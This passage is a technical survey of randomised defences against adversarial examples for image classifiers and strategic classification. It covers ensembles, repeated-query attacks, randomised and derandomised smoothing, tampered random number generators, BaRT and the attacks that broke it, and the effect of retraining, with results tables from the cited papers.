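If all five members were as robust as the first and no perturbation fooled more than one of them, robust accuracy could in theory reach about 88%. The practical limit is 76%, the mixture's accuracy without an attack. The actual robust accuracy was 47%, far below both figures, because perturbations transfer between the members. The mixture reduced adversarial risk from 58% to 53%, about as much as 1.1 networks would if no perturbation fooled more than one of them.

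The two-network version had a robust accuracy of 44.4%. Assuming that the second network is as robust as the first, the two-classifier theorem implies that randomisation helped on only about 5% of images, those where each network was vulnerable but no single perturbation fooled both. An attacker could fool the first network on 58% of images, so having to guess between the networks hindered the attacker on about one in twelve of those.

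The best argument for such mixtures may be that they save computation at inference. Four BARRE networks had a robust accuracy of 46.4%, almost the same as four MRBoost networks that classify every image together, but needed a quarter of the computation per image. The defender still has to train and store all four.

In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the team that invented random resizing and padding) trained mixtures with another method, FRAT, which updates all the networks and their probabilities together. FRAT trains them against a randomised attacker that follows PGD with a little random noise added to each step. The team tested the mixtures on CIFAR-10 with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using two different loss functions.

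| Defence | Standard loss | Loss based on ratios of logit gaps | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adversarially trained network | 49.7% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| BAT, two networks | 53.3% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| FRAT, two networks | 50.9% | 49.3% | 48.5% |
| FRAT, four networks | 52.1% | 50.1% | 49.4% |

BAT looked best under the standard loss and worst under the other loss. Changing the loss function was enough to remove its apparent robustness, without an attack designed for ensembles. Xie and colleagues attribute this to BAT's training, which uses the standard loss to generate adversarial examples. Under the combined attack, FRAT with four networks scored 1.8 points higher than the single network, but each training step took more than four times as long. Xie and colleagues did not test FRAT with ARC, which might have shown a smaller gain.

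### When gaming the classifier has a cost

Random mixtures have shown larger benefits in strategic classification, where people spend money or effort changing their own data to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan or a university place. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) studies a decision-maker who publishes several classifiers and their probabilities, then draws one at random for each decision. Applicants know the mixture but not which classifier will be drawn.

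Geary and Gouk score acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so someone who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 from certain acceptance. Changing one's data by a distance d subtracts 2d²/ε² from the score, so a larger ε means a smaller deduction for the same change. A rejected applicant will therefore move up to a distance of ε for certain acceptance, but only about 0.71ε for a one-in-two chance.

This cost changes the outcome of the perpendicular example. Suppose ε is 1.2 and an applicant is at distance 1 from each of two boundaries. Crossing one boundary costs 1.39 and gains the applicant 2 if the decision-maker always uses that classifier, but only 1 on average under an even mixture. Crossing both gains 2 but requires moving a distance of 1.41, which costs 2.78. Under the mixture, the applicant does best by changing nothing, whereas an attacker who can move up to 1.2 at no cost would succeed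 half the time. The applicant's cost resembles the penalty in Pinot and colleagues' theorem, which fits this setting better than it fits the usual robustness test.

Deterring applicants improves accuracy only if most of those deterred should be rejected. An even mixture can also turn away deserving applicants whom one of the classifiers would have accepted. Geary and Gouk showed that good mixtures combine classifiers that are accurate on unaltered data but require applicants to make different changes to game each one.

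On three tabular datasets, covering card fraud, consumer credit and houses, mixtures of two decision trees improved accuracy over the best single tree by up to 13, 8 and 15 percentage points respectively. Researchers can calculate each applicant's best move against decision trees exactly, so these gains do not depend on a weak attack. But they are the largest gains found across different levels of gaming difficulty. When gaming was very hard or very easy, the mixture had no advantage, and at one intermediate level on the credit data it did slightly worse than the single tree.

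Geary and Gouk selected 30 accurate trees that behaved differently from one another and tested every mixture of each size, choosing among the trees in a mixture with equal probability. Accuracy rose sharply from one tree to two on all three datasets, but larger mixtures improved it only modestly on the fraud data and sometimes reduced it on the other two. Accuracy on the training data followed the same pattern, so overfitting does not explain the decline. Accuracy may fall because an equal mixture must use each added tree as often as the best ones. Geary and Gouk left open whether unequal probabilities would do better.

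They also compared fresh draws with a single tree that the decision-maker keeps secret. The secret tree worked at least as well at first, but applicants could pool reports of past decisions to work out which tree was in use. On the fraud data, the secret tree's advantage disappeared within 100 reports, even though 5% of the reports were wrong. The mixture kept its advantage, because past decisions do not reveal which tree the next draw will select.

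## Repeated attempts, fixed seeds and voting

Making a new random draw for each decision stops past decisions from revealing the next draw, but it also gives a failed attacker another chance. An attacker who can resubmit the same input and needs only one error does not need a perturbation that works on most draws. Defenders can remove these extra chances by reusing the same random numbers, or make them much less useful by voting over many draws.

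### One success in many tries

If a classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each independent try, its chance of being correct on all N tries is pᴺ. With p = 0.99, the chance of 100 correct answers is 37%. A perturbation that fools one draw in 30 has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

A defender needs far more random choices when an attacker can try repeatedly. A hundred choices with no overlap can limit an attacker to a 1% success rate on a single try, but the attacker then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To keep that overall chance at 1%, the defender needs about 10,000 such choices.

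Lucas and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and only has to see the label. The threat is greatest when repeated attempts are easy and a single error is valuable, as when someone wants to get one malicious file past a scanner. It is smaller when the operator blocks repeated submissions or when the attacker needs the same error every time.

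To measure the effect on randomised smoothing, the researchers ran a network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, split the results into groups of n, and took each group's majority label as one prediction. For comparison, they fixed the random seed, the starting number from which a generator computes its sequence, so that every prediction used the same n noise patterns. The test images were not adversarially perturbed, so all the errors came from the network and the noise. The randomised version's accuracy over repeated tries fell below that of the fixed-seed version for every n they compared, including the original method's 100.

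This is a comparison of averages over many images. Suppose that out of 100 images, a randomised classifier always labels 80 correctly and labels the other 20 correctly half the time. It gets about 90 right on the first try, but only about 80 right on all of ten tries. With a fixed seed, about 10 of the 20 uncertain images are always right and 10 always wrong, so accuracy stays near 90 however often the attacker tries. Fresh draws would do better on the 10 that are always wrong. Lucas and colleagues write that pᴺ can never exceed the fixed-seed accuracy on an image. But the fixed-seed accuracy on a single image is either 0 or 1, so the inequality holds only on average.

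The fixed-seed accuracy stays level only if the attacker resubmits exactly the same image. An attacker who changes the image slightly each time gets new chances against a fixed-seed classifier too, and this experiment does not show how quickly the overall chance of success grows with repeated attempts.

Repeated queries also threaten defences that randomise their scores. *Dashed Line Defense* considers a version that returns one of two possible scores at random, but rejects it because an attacker could repeat a query until both had appeared. If the two scores are equally likely, five queries reveal both 94% of the time.

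### The fixed target

The usual objection to removing randomness is that a perturbation that fools a deterministic classifier once will fool it every time, and attackers can share it. *ADS-C* (2026) describes a deterministic defence against copying a classifier through its answers. It accepts that the same inputs will always receive wrong answers, but argues that this may be better for a public service than giving inconsistent answers.

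A white-box attacker who knows the seed also knows the exact noise the classifier will add. In principle this should make the attack easier, because the perturbation only has to work for that noise. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running PGD against both versions of randomised smoothing. With about five or more noisy copies per prediction, the two versions had nearly the same robust accuracy. They concluded that the robustness comes from combining several predictions near the original image, not from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise.

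One likely explanation is that perturbations that work under one set of noise patterns also work under most others, so keeping the seed secret would add little protection. Lucas and colleagues also found that fixing the noise made almost no difference to a defence that adds noise and then refines the image using an energy-based model, a network that scores how typical an image is. Fixing the noise did weaken a similar defence based on diffusion models. These results come from PGD, so fixing the noise might still matter more against an attack designed to exploit a known seed.

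### What a vote changes

A defender can also average over the randomness by taking a majority vote over many draws. If the best perturbation fools 40% of draws, it succeeds 40% of the time against a single draw but almost never against a vote over very many draws. If it fools 60% of draws, such a vote almost always gives the wrong label. Voting therefore helps the defender only on inputs where every allowed perturbation fools fewer than half of the draws.

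When a perturbation fools close to half the draws, a vote of ordinary size still has a somewhat random result. Suppose a two-label classifier votes over 100 draws and ties count as errors. If a perturbation fools 30% of draws, the vote goes wrong about once in 45,000 tries, so repetition barely helps the attacker. If it fools 45%, the vote goes wrong 18% of the time, and an attacker succeeds within ten tries 87% of the time. An attacker who can retry therefore needs a perturbation that fools nearly half the draws, rather than most of them.

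### How smoothing turns votes into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move an input to change the outcome of an ideal vote over all possible noise. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common label has a vote share of p_A, and the runner-up has a share of p_B. No perturbation with a straight-line length below R can change the winning label, where

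R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, with σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

With two labels, the proof looks for the classifier that would lose the most votes when the attacker moves the input by δ. This worst case has a straight boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the input a distance ‖δ‖ towards that boundary lowers the winning share from p_A to

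Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The worst-case classifier's vote share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Every other classifier with the same initial vote share loses fewer votes, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network. No stronger guarantee is possible from the vote shares alone.

The ideal vote is deterministic, so its protection does not depend on secrecy. An attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the network and σ still cannot change the label within R. Randomness is needed only because nobody can calculate a neural network's exact vote shares under Gaussian noise.

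Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate the shares from a sample. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower limit on its share. They assume that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. It certifies too large a radius with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.

The sample size limits the radius even for a perfect classifier. If all n copies receive the same label, the lower limit on that label's share is α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, this gives a radius of 1.5σ for 100 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000.

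The table shows their ImageNet results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the given radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

These radii are small compared with the usual perturbation budget. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of straight-line length about 12. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that certificates can still require hundreds or thousands of runs per input, although newer methods need fewer because they stop early.

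Cohen and colleagues use a smaller vote to return a label without a radius, which takes 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain often with a perturbation slightly shorter than R.

The procedure returns a label other than the ideal vote's with probability at most α per run, but the chance of at least one such error grows with repeated attempts. If the probability per run were 0.001, the most that α = 0.001 allows, an attacker would succeed within 1,000 tries 63% of the time. Setting α to one in a million lowers this to 0.1% but causes more abstentions. Lucas and colleagues took the most common label in each group, so their test shows how a plain vote performs under repeated attempts.

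### Why a known seed voids the guarantee

The certificate describes the ideal vote, which the deployed classifier only approximates by sampling noise. The approximation is reliable for any image the attacker submits if the noise is fresh, because the attacker must choose the image before the defence draws the noise. If the seed is known and reused, the attacker can tailor the perturbation to the noise.

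For example, an attacker facing 100 known noise patterns could look for a perturbation that fools the network under 60 of them, even if it would fool the network under only 20% of all possible patterns. A vote over all possible patterns would still be correct, but the actual classifier, which uses only those 100, would be wrong every time. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate no longer holds with a fixed seed for this reason, although their PGD attacks gained almost nothing from knowing the seed.

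### Small spaces with exact guarantees

When the randomisation space is small, a defender can evaluate every choice in it instead of sampling. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) used this approach against attackers who can change pixels by any amount but only within one small square, for example by placing a sticker on a road sign.

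The classifier labels the image from one vertical band at a time, with the rest blanked out. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so the band has 32 possible positions, counting those that wrap around the edge. The classifier runs on all 32 and returns the label with the most votes. A patch m pixels wide can touch a band s pixels wide in only m + s − 1 positions, so with m = 5 and s = 4 it can affect at most 8 of the 32 votes.

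Each affected band can switch its vote from the winning label to a rival, which reduces the winner's lead by two, so the patch can reduce the lead by at most 16. If the lead is larger than that, no patch of this size can change the answer, wherever the attacker puts it. The guarantee is exact, and an attacker gains nothing by trying again because the classifier makes no random draws.

This method certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against 5-by-5 patches, compared with 30.3% for the earlier certified defence. On validation images, evaluating every band also did better than sampling bands at random (57.4% compared with 50.4% under the same voting rule) because it removed the estimation error.

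A larger randomisation space can let a patch affect a larger share of the draws. On an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, there are 635,376 ways to keep four individually chosen pixels, and 46% of them include part of the patch. A 2-by-2 block also keeps four pixels but has only 64 possible positions, and 25% of them touch the patch.

The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations spread over the whole image, which can affect every band at once. Under such an attack, the defended classifier did somewhat worse than an undefended one. Larger images were also harder to certify. On ImageNet, 13.9% of images were certified against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

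*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes derandomised smoothing as one of the two main families of certified patch defence and reports that vision transformers later made it faster and more robust. Some rivals run faster but have other weaknesses. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), PatchGuard gives stronger guarantees for a chosen patch size but none for even slightly larger patches.

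Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, extended exact voting to perturbations that can affect the whole image, with a limit on the sum of all the changes to pixel values. In the main version, the defence draws a threshold for each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the defence replaces the pixel value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. A threshold above 1 leaves the range whole, so the pixel value becomes 0.5.

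A change to a pixel alters the processed image only if the threshold falls between the old and new values. For a change of size d, this happens with probability d/(2λ). Adding these probabilities over all pixels shows that a perturbation with total size D can change each label's vote share by at most D/(2λ).

The sum is valid even if the thresholds depend on one another. The defence can therefore fix a pattern of offsets in advance and move all the thresholds together by one random shift. Because digital images have a limited number of pixel levels, the shift has only 510λ possible values, and the classifier can evaluate them all. The offsets come from a stored seed, but knowing the seed does not help the attacker, since the guarantee holds for any offsets and involves no estimation.

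The same trick fails for noise that the defence adds directly to pixels. For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might answer "yes" if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same noise to both pixels leaves their difference unchanged, so the image (0.8, 0.2) always gets a "yes" and (0.6, 0.4) always gets a "no", although the pixel values differ by only 0.4 in total. Independent uniform noise between −0.5 and 0.5 on each pixel would limit the change in vote share to 0.4.

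On CIFAR-10, the exact method certified 36% of images against a total change of 4, compared with 27% for added uniform noise. At the highest noise level tested, it took 0.41 seconds per image instead of 13.44, because it ran the network about 3,100 times rather than 100,000. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the new type of noise at high noise levels and from exact counting at intermediate levels. A total change of 4 is still far below the usual budget of 8/255 per value, which adds up to about 96 across a CIFAR-10 image.

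### Drawing the random choices in advance

Many randomisation spaces are too large to evaluate completely. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, proved that a vote over a fixed sample can be almost as robust, even if the attacker knows the sample. The defender makes t draws once, in advance, and uses a majority vote over them for every input. The required number is

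t = (100/η²) · log( |A| / δ )

Here |A| is the number of perturbed versions of the input that the attacker can choose from, η is a safety margin, and δ is a small allowed failure rate. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the sample, the adversarial risk of the vote is at most δ plus the share of inputs for which some perturbed version is misclassified on at least a fraction ½ − η of all draws.

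The logarithm appears because the chance that the sample gives the wrong result for a given perturbation shrinks exponentially with t, so a moderately larger sample can cover a much larger set of perturbations. The set has to be finite, as it is for digital images with whole-number pixel levels.

An attacker limited to changes of 8/255 can shift each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by any whole number from −8 to 8, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ options. With η = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, the formula still requires about 14 million draws. Hoeffding's inequality, applied directly, lowers this to about 70,000. A vote over five or 100 fixed noise patterns falls far short of either number, so the theorem does not explain why fixed seeds did so well in the tests by Lucas and colleagues.

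Ahmadi and colleagues also tested the idea on a defence that replaces three quarters of the filters in a network's first layer with random, untrained ones. The original defence draws new filters for each input, but their version used 11 networks, each trained with its own fixed filters.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Vote over 11 fixed sets of filters | Vote over 30 fresh sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 85.8% |
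| Single step | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| PGD-20 | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| AutoAttack | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed filters did slightly better under every attack. However, each network had trained with the filters it would use, an advantage unrelated to the theorem. AutoAttack, a suite of strong attacks, did less damage here than a single gradient step, so these tests probably overstate the robustness of both versions.

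### Faulty and tampered random numbers

Defences that make fresh draws also depend on the quality of their random number generator. A one-draw defence needs numbers that the attacker cannot predict. If an attacker can work out the generator's internal state, they can predict the next draw, and the defence is in effect a fixed classifier. Randomised smoothing can tolerate an attacker who knows the noise distribution, but its certificates are valid only if the noise has that distribution.

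In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) showed how tampering with a random number generator can produce false certificates. They modified PCG64, NumPy's default generator, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each. One modification turned negative noise values positive, either always or some of the time. Another shrank some values towards zero, so the copies stayed closer to the original image. The table covers images that received the same label with and without tampering.

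| Modification | Largest increase in certified radius | Share of images with an increase of 1.5 times or more |
|---|---|---|
| All negative values made positive | 81 times | 28% |
| Some negative values made positive | 18 times | 9% |
| Some values shrunk | 6 times | 7% |

The image with the 81-fold increase must have had an honest radius below 0.01, because no certified radius can exceed about 0.8 with these settings. The share of images with a large increase is therefore a better measure of the danger. When Cohen and colleagues attacked images beyond their honest radius, they succeeded on 17% of them at 1.5 times the radius and 53% at twice the radius.

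Standard tests can miss this tampering. Of NIST's 15 statistical tests for random number generators, the three that best detected the modifications have a recommended minimum input of 100 bits, but they needed more than about 100,000 bits to catch the two subtler modifications reliably. A test of whether 5,000 noise values followed a normal distribution caught the partial sign change, but the shrunken values passed at NIST's recommended threshold.

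These experiments make the strong assumption that the attacker controls the generator. Dahiya and colleagues point to a precedent in Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator through which the US National Security Agency weakened encryption software. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a study of randomness in machine-learning software, also lists inflated robustness figures among the aims of an attacker who targets randomised smoothing. Dahiya and colleagues call for new standards that test the distributions machine learning uses, because a cryptographic generator can produce unpredictable bits that later software turns into noise with the wrong distribution.

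## Larger randomisation spaces and what retraining takes back

Attackers defeated random crops and random padding because a perturbation that fooled the network under some draws fooled it under nearly all the others. Defenders responded by applying many kinds of random transformation one after another. These larger randomisation spaces resisted ordinary attacks for longer. But the classifier is also less accurate on heavily transformed images, so the defender has to retrain it on them. Retraining makes the classifier less sensitive to the transformations, so it gives similar answers whichever ones the defence draws.

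### A barrage of 25 transformations

The best-known attempt at a larger randomisation space is BaRT, the "barrage of random transforms" of Raff and colleagues. Its 25 transformations include added noise, several kinds of blurring, reduced colour precision and a swirl that twists part of the image. For each image, BaRT picks several transformations, gives each one random settings and applies them in random order.

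The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of transformations applied. There are 25 × 24 × 23 = 13,800 ordered choices of three from the 25 transformations, 6,375,600 of five, and about 12 trillion of ten. BaRT allows fewer because it sorts the transformations into ten groups and takes at most one from each, but random settings, such as the swirl's strength, radius and centre, multiply the number again.

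Each transformation alone is a weak defence that the designers could defeat every time. They expected the combination to be much stronger because a single perturbation would have to survive every possible sequence. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)* gives the team's results on ImageNet. The last column counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's top five.

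| Network | No attack | Under attack | Under attack, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 76% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, five transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, ten transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

Raff and colleagues described this as an improvement of up to 24 times over earlier work, the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. The ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained network did so badly. Still, 36% would have been a remarkable result for ImageNet, and attacks meant to produce a chosen label never succeeded against ten transformations.

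The team tested BaRT with PGD, averaging the gradient over up to 40 random draws per step. Together, the attacks took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, a server with several powerful graphics processors. NVIDIA presents this computing time as part of the protection, comparing it to cryptography, where breaking a code is possible in principle but takes too much computation to attempt. The comparison holds only if no other attack needs much less computation or works much better.

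### An attack with the wrong gradients

Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient. Reducing colour precision, for instance, rounds each pixel value, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the output the same. Raff and colleagues therefore used backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses a substitute gradient in the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had used BPDA against Guo and colleagues' defences, treating each transformation as if it left the image unchanged. Raff and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation.

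Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that these imitations were poor. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels at most 11 places away, but when the defence enlarges a crop to full size, pixels can move much further across a 224-pixel image. The networks had also trained only on unaltered images, whereas during an attack they receive images that other transformations have already altered. Because the attack multiplies the gradients of successive transformations, one bad imitation can spoil the gradient for the whole sequence.

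The researchers rebuilt BaRT because the original code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They applied ten transformations per draw and attacked with 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. When a transformation had an exact gradient, they used it instead of an approximation. They also tested a version of BaRT that contained only transformations with exact gradients.

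| Source of the gradient | BaRT with 26 types | BaRT with 21 differentiable types |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most types | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Pretending that nothing changed | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where available | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacking with exact gradients cut accuracy from 52.3% to 25.2%. Even an attack that treated the transformations as doing nothing worked better than one that imitated them, so a large part of BaRT's apparent robustness came from a faulty attack. The original 36% is not directly comparable with these figures, because it was for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the rebuilt defence was tested on only ten.

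The two columns also show how a weak attack can mislead a designer. In tests with the imitation networks, removing five types of transformation appeared to make the defence 13 points more robust. With exact gradients, removing them changed robustness by less than one point.

### A tuned defence and a stronger attack

BaRT's designers had not optimised its settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues tried to build the strongest defence of this kind before attacking it. They collected 33 types of transformation and replaced operations such as rounding with smooth versions, so every type had a usable gradient. They then tuned the strength or frequency of each type to maximise accuracy under attack. For this they used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next settings. The finished defence averaged the classifier's scores over 20 draws for each image.

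| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| PGD with EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| The researchers' own attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the tuned defence withstood standard EOT on most images. More draws per step didn't strengthen the attack. After 200 steps, accuracy was about 75% with 5 or 10 draws and 76% with 20. AutoAttack did even worse, partly because it usually stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which against a stochastic defence shows only that the perturbation fooled one draw.

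The researchers' attack still used gradients from ten draws per step, but with three main changes:

- **A different loss.** The attack averages the logits over the draws and maximises the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one. Each draw then has equal weight, whereas the standard loss gives little weight to draws under which the classifier is still confident of the correct label.
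- **Gradients that transfer better.** A ResNet consists of blocks with direct connections that bypass them. The attack halves the part of the gradient that passes through the blocks, because the part that follows the direct connections carries over better from one draw to another.
- **Momentum.** Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps six running totals of past gradients, which fade at different rates, and steps in the direction of their average.

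Of the three changes, momentum had the largest effect. Momentum alone reduced accuracy to 23%, while the other two changes together reduced it only to 51%. This fits the earlier finding that an attack can average over random draws across its steps, which momentum does directly.

The attack also made its gradients less noisy by using the same types of transformation in the same order for all ten draws in a step and varying only their settings. This biases each step towards one sequence, but it reduced accuracy under standard EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. An attacker doesn't need an unbiased gradient at each step if the sequence changes from one step to the next.

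The attack fooled the defence on about 93% of the Imagenette images that the defence had classified correctly. Perturbations that could fool the defence therefore existed for nearly all of these images, and the large randomisation space had only made them much harder to find. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before the defence's accuracy levelled off.

The CIFAR-10 result is more mixed. The 29.9% accuracy under attack may reflect some real protection, since an ordinary network had 0%, but a better attack could lower it. Ordinary adversarial training reached 45.3% without any randomness, with nearly the same accuracy on clean images.

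Sitawarin and colleagues combined the two methods by training their defence on adversarial examples made with 50 steps of the new attack, about five times the usual number. Accuracy under attack rose to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette, where Mądry and colleagues' method alone gave 37.1%. Fifty steps were too few to produce strong adversarial examples against a defence that took over 1,000 steps to break. Noisy gradients also make the defence harder to train, because adversarial training depends on finding good attacks quickly.

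### Why retraining makes draws alike

A network trained on ordinary photographs often fails on images that a defence has swirled, blurred or covered in noise. The usual remedy is to continue training it on transformed images, with a new draw for each one. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* argues that this remedy removes the protection. Gao and colleagues call a classifier F invariant under a randomisation space Θ if

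F(t_θ(x)) = F(x) for every θ in Θ and every input x.

Training on transformed images pushes the classifier towards this condition because it rewards the same correct label under every draw. If the condition held exactly, including for perturbed images, any perturbation that fooled the classifier without a transformation would also fool it under every draw. An attacker could then ignore the defence, and the effective variety would be 1 wherever such a perturbation existed.

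Larger randomisation spaces make retraining slower as well as more necessary. In the same researchers' tests, 30 passes through the Imagenette training images took 18 minutes with one or two transformations, 70 minutes with three to five, and three hours with six. Much of the extra time came from transformations that ran on the main processor instead of the graphics card, so better software would reduce it.

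### A model with one number per input

Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs that are single numbers. Half the inputs have the label −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1, and the other half have the label +1 and follow one with mean +1. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1, and the best classifier returns the sign of the input.

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The undefended classifier is right on Φ(1) = 84.1% of inputs. An attacker can move each input up to ε = 1 towards the boundary at zero, so the classifier stays right only on inputs that start more than 1 from the boundary on the correct side. These make up Φ(0) = 50% of all inputs. The researchers measure robust accuracy only on inputs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, which gives 50/84.1 = 59.4%.

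For each input, the defence draws a random number θ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1, and adds it to the input. The two classes now centre on 0 and 2, and the standard deviation within each rises to √2. The classifier's boundary is still at 0, so it mislabels half of the −1 class. Accuracy without an attack falls to 71.1%, but robust accuracy rises to 70.4%.

Retraining moves the boundary to 1, halfway between the shifted classes. This raises clean accuracy to 76.0% and lowers robust accuracy to 65.8%. A majority vote over very many draws cancels the noise and returns the same label as the undefended classifier. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the same model. The second-to-last shows the share of all inputs that stay correct under attack, and the last shows how often one run of the classifier, or the vote, agrees with the undefended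 classifier on unattacked inputs.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy among initially correct inputs | Correct under attack, all inputs | Agreement with undefended classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% | 100% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% | 75% |
| Noise added, then retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% | 82% |
| Retrained, with a large vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% | 100% |

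Gao and colleagues prove that this pattern holds throughout retraining. As the boundary k moves from 0 to 1, clean accuracy and agreement with the undefended classifier rise steadily, and robust accuracy falls. Voting then completes both changes. The formulas for clean accuracy and for the share of inputs that stay correct under attack are

clean(k) = ½ [ Φ(k/√2) + Φ((2 − k)/√2) ]

attacked(k) = ½ [ Φ((k − 1)/√2) + Φ((1 − k)/√2) ]

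The two terms in the second formula add up to 1 because Φ(−z) = 1 − Φ(z). The share of inputs that survive the attack is therefore exactly one half for every k. Robust accuracy is one half divided by clean accuracy, so it falls as clean accuracy rises.

In this example, the noise doesn't protect a larger share of inputs from the attacker. Robust accuracy rises only because the classifier gets fewer inputs right to begin with. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that these defences appear robust because of the errors they introduce.

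### What the model leaves out

What the theorem implies for the defender depends on how robustness is measured. With a smaller budget of ε = 0.5, retraining still lowers robust accuracy among initially correct inputs, from 85.7% to 83.9%. But the share of all inputs that stay correct under attack rises from 60.9% to 63.8%, and reaches 69.1% with a large vote. Retraining therefore helps the defender by this measure, which most tests of defences use. With a budget above 1, the noise keeps a larger share of inputs correct under attack than no defence does, and retraining removes part of that gain.

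Much of the change in the model's robust accuracy also has nothing to do with randomness. Adding 1 to every input, without noise, would raise robust accuracy from 59.4% to 67.7%. Random noise with σ = 1 adds only another 2.7 points, for a total of 70.4% according to the formula, although the appendix once prints 67.7% for the noisy classifier. Retraining moves the boundary to undo the fixed shift but leaves the noise in place, so the retrained classifier still agrees with the undefended one on only 82% of inputs.

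The model also has only one dimension, so the best attack is the same whatever θ the defence draws. The attacker increases a −1 input and decreases a +1 input. As in the earlier example of classifiers with parallel boundaries, the attacker avoids the main difficulty of having to choose between draws. The model therefore can't show how retraining affects draws that require different perturbations.

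The vote restores the undefended classifier because the boundary is a single point and the noise around it is symmetrical. An image classifier has a curved boundary in thousands of dimensions, and averaging over noise can change its shape. Randomised smoothing relies on this to guarantee that the label stays the same within a certain distance of the input. A vote can therefore give a deterministic answer without restoring the original classifier.

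The main gap between the theorem and real networks is in how they handle perturbed images. Ordinary retraining uses clean photographs, so it rewards consistent answers only on transformed versions of those. In principle, a classifier could label a clean image correctly under every draw and still respond differently from draw to draw once an attacker perturbs the image. The theorem does not rule this out, so experiments must test whether consistency on clean images extends to perturbed ones.

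### Before and after retraining

Gao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding Gaussian noise to each image. They ran the same attack on a network before and after retraining it with that noise. The attack targeted one fixed label and used 100 steps, 20 noise draws per step and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The noise level σ is given for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
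|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

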